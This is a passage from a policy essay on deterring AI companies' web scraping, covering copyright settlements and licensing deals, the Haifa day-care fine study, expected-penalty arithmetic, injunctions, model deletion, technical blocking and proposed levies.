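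The settlement also became easier for Anthropic to afford as it grew. When the parties filed it in September 2025, $1.5 billion was more than the company's revenue for that quarter. A year later, it equaled eight days of revenue. A company that expects to grow this fast may reasonably decide to copy material and settle any lawsuits later.

### What other companies did after lawsuits

Some AI companies have bought licences from companies that sued them. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in Brazil in 2025, demanding that it stop collecting articles without permission or payment. The case ended in a partnership, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*. Folha now supplies news to ChatGPT, which shows summaries with links to the articles. The companies did not disclose the price. Copyhype (2025) reported a similar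 result in the music industry, where Warner Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio and licensed its music for a new service.

The public learns almost nothing from other settlements. News Corp had accused Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of scraping its journalism and selling it to AI companies. On 2 December 2026 they agreed to drop all their claims permanently. Katz (2026), in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*, reports that they did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Brave paid or changed what its crawler does. Brave still faces similar lawsuits from four other newspapers.

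Some companies carried on much as before after being fined, sued or told to stop. Clearview kept its face database despite the European fines. Reddit alleges that Perplexity cited the site far more often after receiving a demand to stop. OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt nearly two years into its court fight with The New York Times.

AI companies want reliable, current news for their chatbots, and would probably have paid for some of it without any legal threat. A licence signed after a lawsuit is therefore not necessarily a success for deterrence. OpenAI licensed news from the Associated Press in July 2023, five months before The New York Times sued it. The Columbia Journalism Review counted nearly 20 media groups with OpenAI licences, and noted that not all publishers seeking payment had gone to court.

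Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, less than four months after the judge approved the book settlement. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects the deal with election night. The Associated Press counts votes in American elections, so Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to pay. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike unresolved legal risks. The settlement may have influenced the decision too, but we can't tell how much from the dates.

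Continued scraping does not prove that deterrence has failed, because companies might have scraped even more without the lawsuits. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright cases that month, but lawsuits often concern copying that happened years earlier, so the count may not reflect current scraping.

A better test would use server logs from many websites with the same robots.txt rules. Researchers could compare how often crawlers entered forbidden pages before and after a major ruling, with companies the ruling did not affect as a comparison. This method would still miss crawlers that began hiding their names in response to the ruling.

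### Can a fine become a price?

A fine may even increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for being ten or more minutes late, while the other four charged nothing. The fine ended after week 16. The table gives the average weekly number of late arrivals per centre, calculated from the study's figures.

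| | Weeks 1–4, no fines | Weeks 5–16, fines at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced fines | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four comparison centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at daycare centers that fined parents for them, and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had previously worried about an unknown and possibly serious reaction, such as losing the child's place, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge.

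An AI company could come to treat a $15,000 daily penalty as a business expense. Its managers may have avoided disguised crawlers because they feared a scandal or an unpredictable lawsuit, and a fixed penalty could replace that fear with a known cost. Worse, a regulatory fine goes to the state, so the company would be buying access to a newspaper's articles without paying the newspaper.

This objection is good against small, predictable fines but weak against large ones. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves say that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. A baby-sitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so for anyone who was an hour late, the fine cost less than a baby-sitter. The parents also knew their children's teachers and may have felt guilty about keeping them at work, whereas a company that already ignores robots.txt probably has less guilt for a fine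 to remove.

When a French city later fined late parents, it got a different result. Its fines increased with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the city could eventually exclude the child. The AI Act is closer to this system than to Haifa's, because its maximum fine rises with a company's turnover and the Commission can restrict a model's sale.

Whether it is objectionable for a penalty to work as a price for scraping depends on the rights of website owners. If they are entitled only to compensation, a developer that pays for the full harm has done nothing wrong, but no later payment is an adequate substitute for asking owners who have a right to refuse.

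### Operators that cannot pay or stay hidden

Raising a fine above the value of a company's assets does not make it a stronger deterrent. Suppose a small scraping firm has $1 million in assets, expects to gain $200,000 from a job, and has a 5% chance of paying a penalty. Even if the fine is $1 billion, the firm can lose only its $1 million, so the expected cost is $50,000, which is less than the gain. Lack of money also limited what Clearview could pay in its American class action.

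Higher fines therefore may not stop small scrapers, and large developers could buy data from them instead of taking the risk themselves. The best response is to make the buyer liable when it directs the scraping, as Reddit is trying to do with Perplexity. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell recommend imprisonment only after fines have exhausted an offender's wealth and only if the harm prevented is great enough, which it surely isn't for most scraping.

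Fines also fall mainly on operators whose crawlers identify themselves. If a law penalised ignoring a site's refusal, the operator of a named crawler with a 50% chance of paying a $10 million penalty would face an expected cost of $5 million. With a disguised crawler and a 5% chance of paying, the expected cost would be $500,000. Raising the penalty for both widens this gap, which gives operators more reason to disguise their crawlers.

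A legislature could respond by penalising the disguise separately. In this example, the penalty for a disguised crawler would have to be at least $100 million to make honesty cheaper. Economists call this marginal deterrence, which means giving offenders a reason to choose the less harmful offence. The penalty would still work only if regulators caught some disguised crawlers, perhaps through canary tokens or documents from other lawsuits.

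The objection is weaker for rules that named crawlers already follow. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt in the 2024 tests, so a law requiring them to do so would have required little change from their operators. It would burden fetchers much more if they openly ignore the file because a user asked for the page.

### Injunctions

If an operator disobeys an injunction, the website's owner only has to prove the disobedience, without having to win the original case again. The court can keep increasing the penalty, which is useful against a rich company that would be willing to pay a fixed amount every year.

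Injunctions avoid the problem of measuring loss, but they work only against a known operator within the court's jurisdiction. They are also hard to get. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test American courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that even an owner who wins the case must show that money would not be an adequate remedy. A publisher that has offered to sell a licence will struggle to show this. In Delhi, ANI's offer to license its work to OpenAI counted against ANI for much the same reason.

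Negotiating is sensible for publishers, but every price they name makes it easier for a judge to award them money and let the copying continue.

### Deleting data and models

A court or regulator can also take away what the scraper gained. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission went further with Everalbum, a photo storage app maker that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC required the company to delete the resulting models and algorithms as well as certain photographs.

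Deletion changes the calculation less than one might expect. Suppose it removes the entire gain whenever enforcement succeeds. The scraper keeps *g* with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise loses *g* and pays *F*. Scraping no longer pays if

*F* > *g* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

When *p* is 0.05, deletion lowers the necessary fine only from 20 times the gain to 19 times. When *p* is 0.5, it lowers the fine from twice the gain to an amount equal to the gain. Deletion therefore helps most against companies that regulators can already reach and does little to deter those that expect to escape. Even these reductions are optimistic, because a company may have sold a model for years before anyone orders its deletion.

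Deleting a dataset is fairly easy if the developer has kept records. Removing one newspaper's influence from a trained model is much harder, and the only certain method is usually to retrain it without the newspaper's articles. In most cases, it would be disproportionate to destroy a model used by millions of people because a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful. Destroying a database like Clearview's would be more reasonable, because nearly everything in it came from scraping.

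### Technical blocking

A block works before anyone has identified the operator, and it doesn't matter which country the operator is in. It also makes scraping more expensive, because the operator has to rent residential proxies, solve CAPTCHAs and repair its software whenever the defences change. If these costs come to *c*, the condition for deterrence becomes

*p* × *F* + *c* > *g*

If a site's pages are worth $100,000 to a scraper and *p* is 0.05, the penalty must exceed $2 million when the site has no block. If a block adds $60,000 to the cost of scraping, the remaining gain is $40,000 and a penalty of just over $800,000 is enough. For a site whose pages are worth very little, the block alone may be enough to deter scraping.

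Blocking can also help in court, because a site with a working anti-bot test is more likely to win a section 1201 claim than one that relies on robots.txt. For most websites, blocking is therefore a better first investment than a lawsuit.

Blocking scrapers puts the burden on the website and its readers. A strict filter annoys people who use privacy tools and may shut out archives and researchers. A determined scraper with a large budget will often get through. Blocking is also a poor choice for a site that cannot stop Google from training on its content without risking its place in search results.

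### Licences and levies

A licence reduces the gain from scraping by giving developers a lawful way to get the same pages. If a site charges $10,000 for access, a developer saves at most $10,000 by scraping it instead, and may pay anyway to get a clean, reliable feed. Large publishers can negotiate licences individually, but small sites would need a standard price or an organisation to bargain for them, because a lawyer could cost more than the fee.

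A levy would avoid negotiation. Many European countries already charge a levy on devices and blank media that people use for private copying, and collecting societies distribute the money to artists and authors. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a comparable scheme for AI, in which developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties.

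A levy on revenue would be simpler to impose because nobody would have to trace a crawler or prove which pages it copied. The government would only need to know a company's revenue. But dividing the money would be difficult. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise about $680 million a year. If ten million websites shared it equally, each would get $68. Paying according to use would give more to newspapers and popular reference sites, but developers would have to disclose what they had used, and somebody would have to check those disclosures.

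Levies also make it harder to object to scraping on principle. A photographer who doesn't want her pictures in an image generator would receive a small payment but have no right to refuse their use. The companies that are hardest to fine would also be hard to tax, since a foreign scraper with no local revenue would owe nothing.
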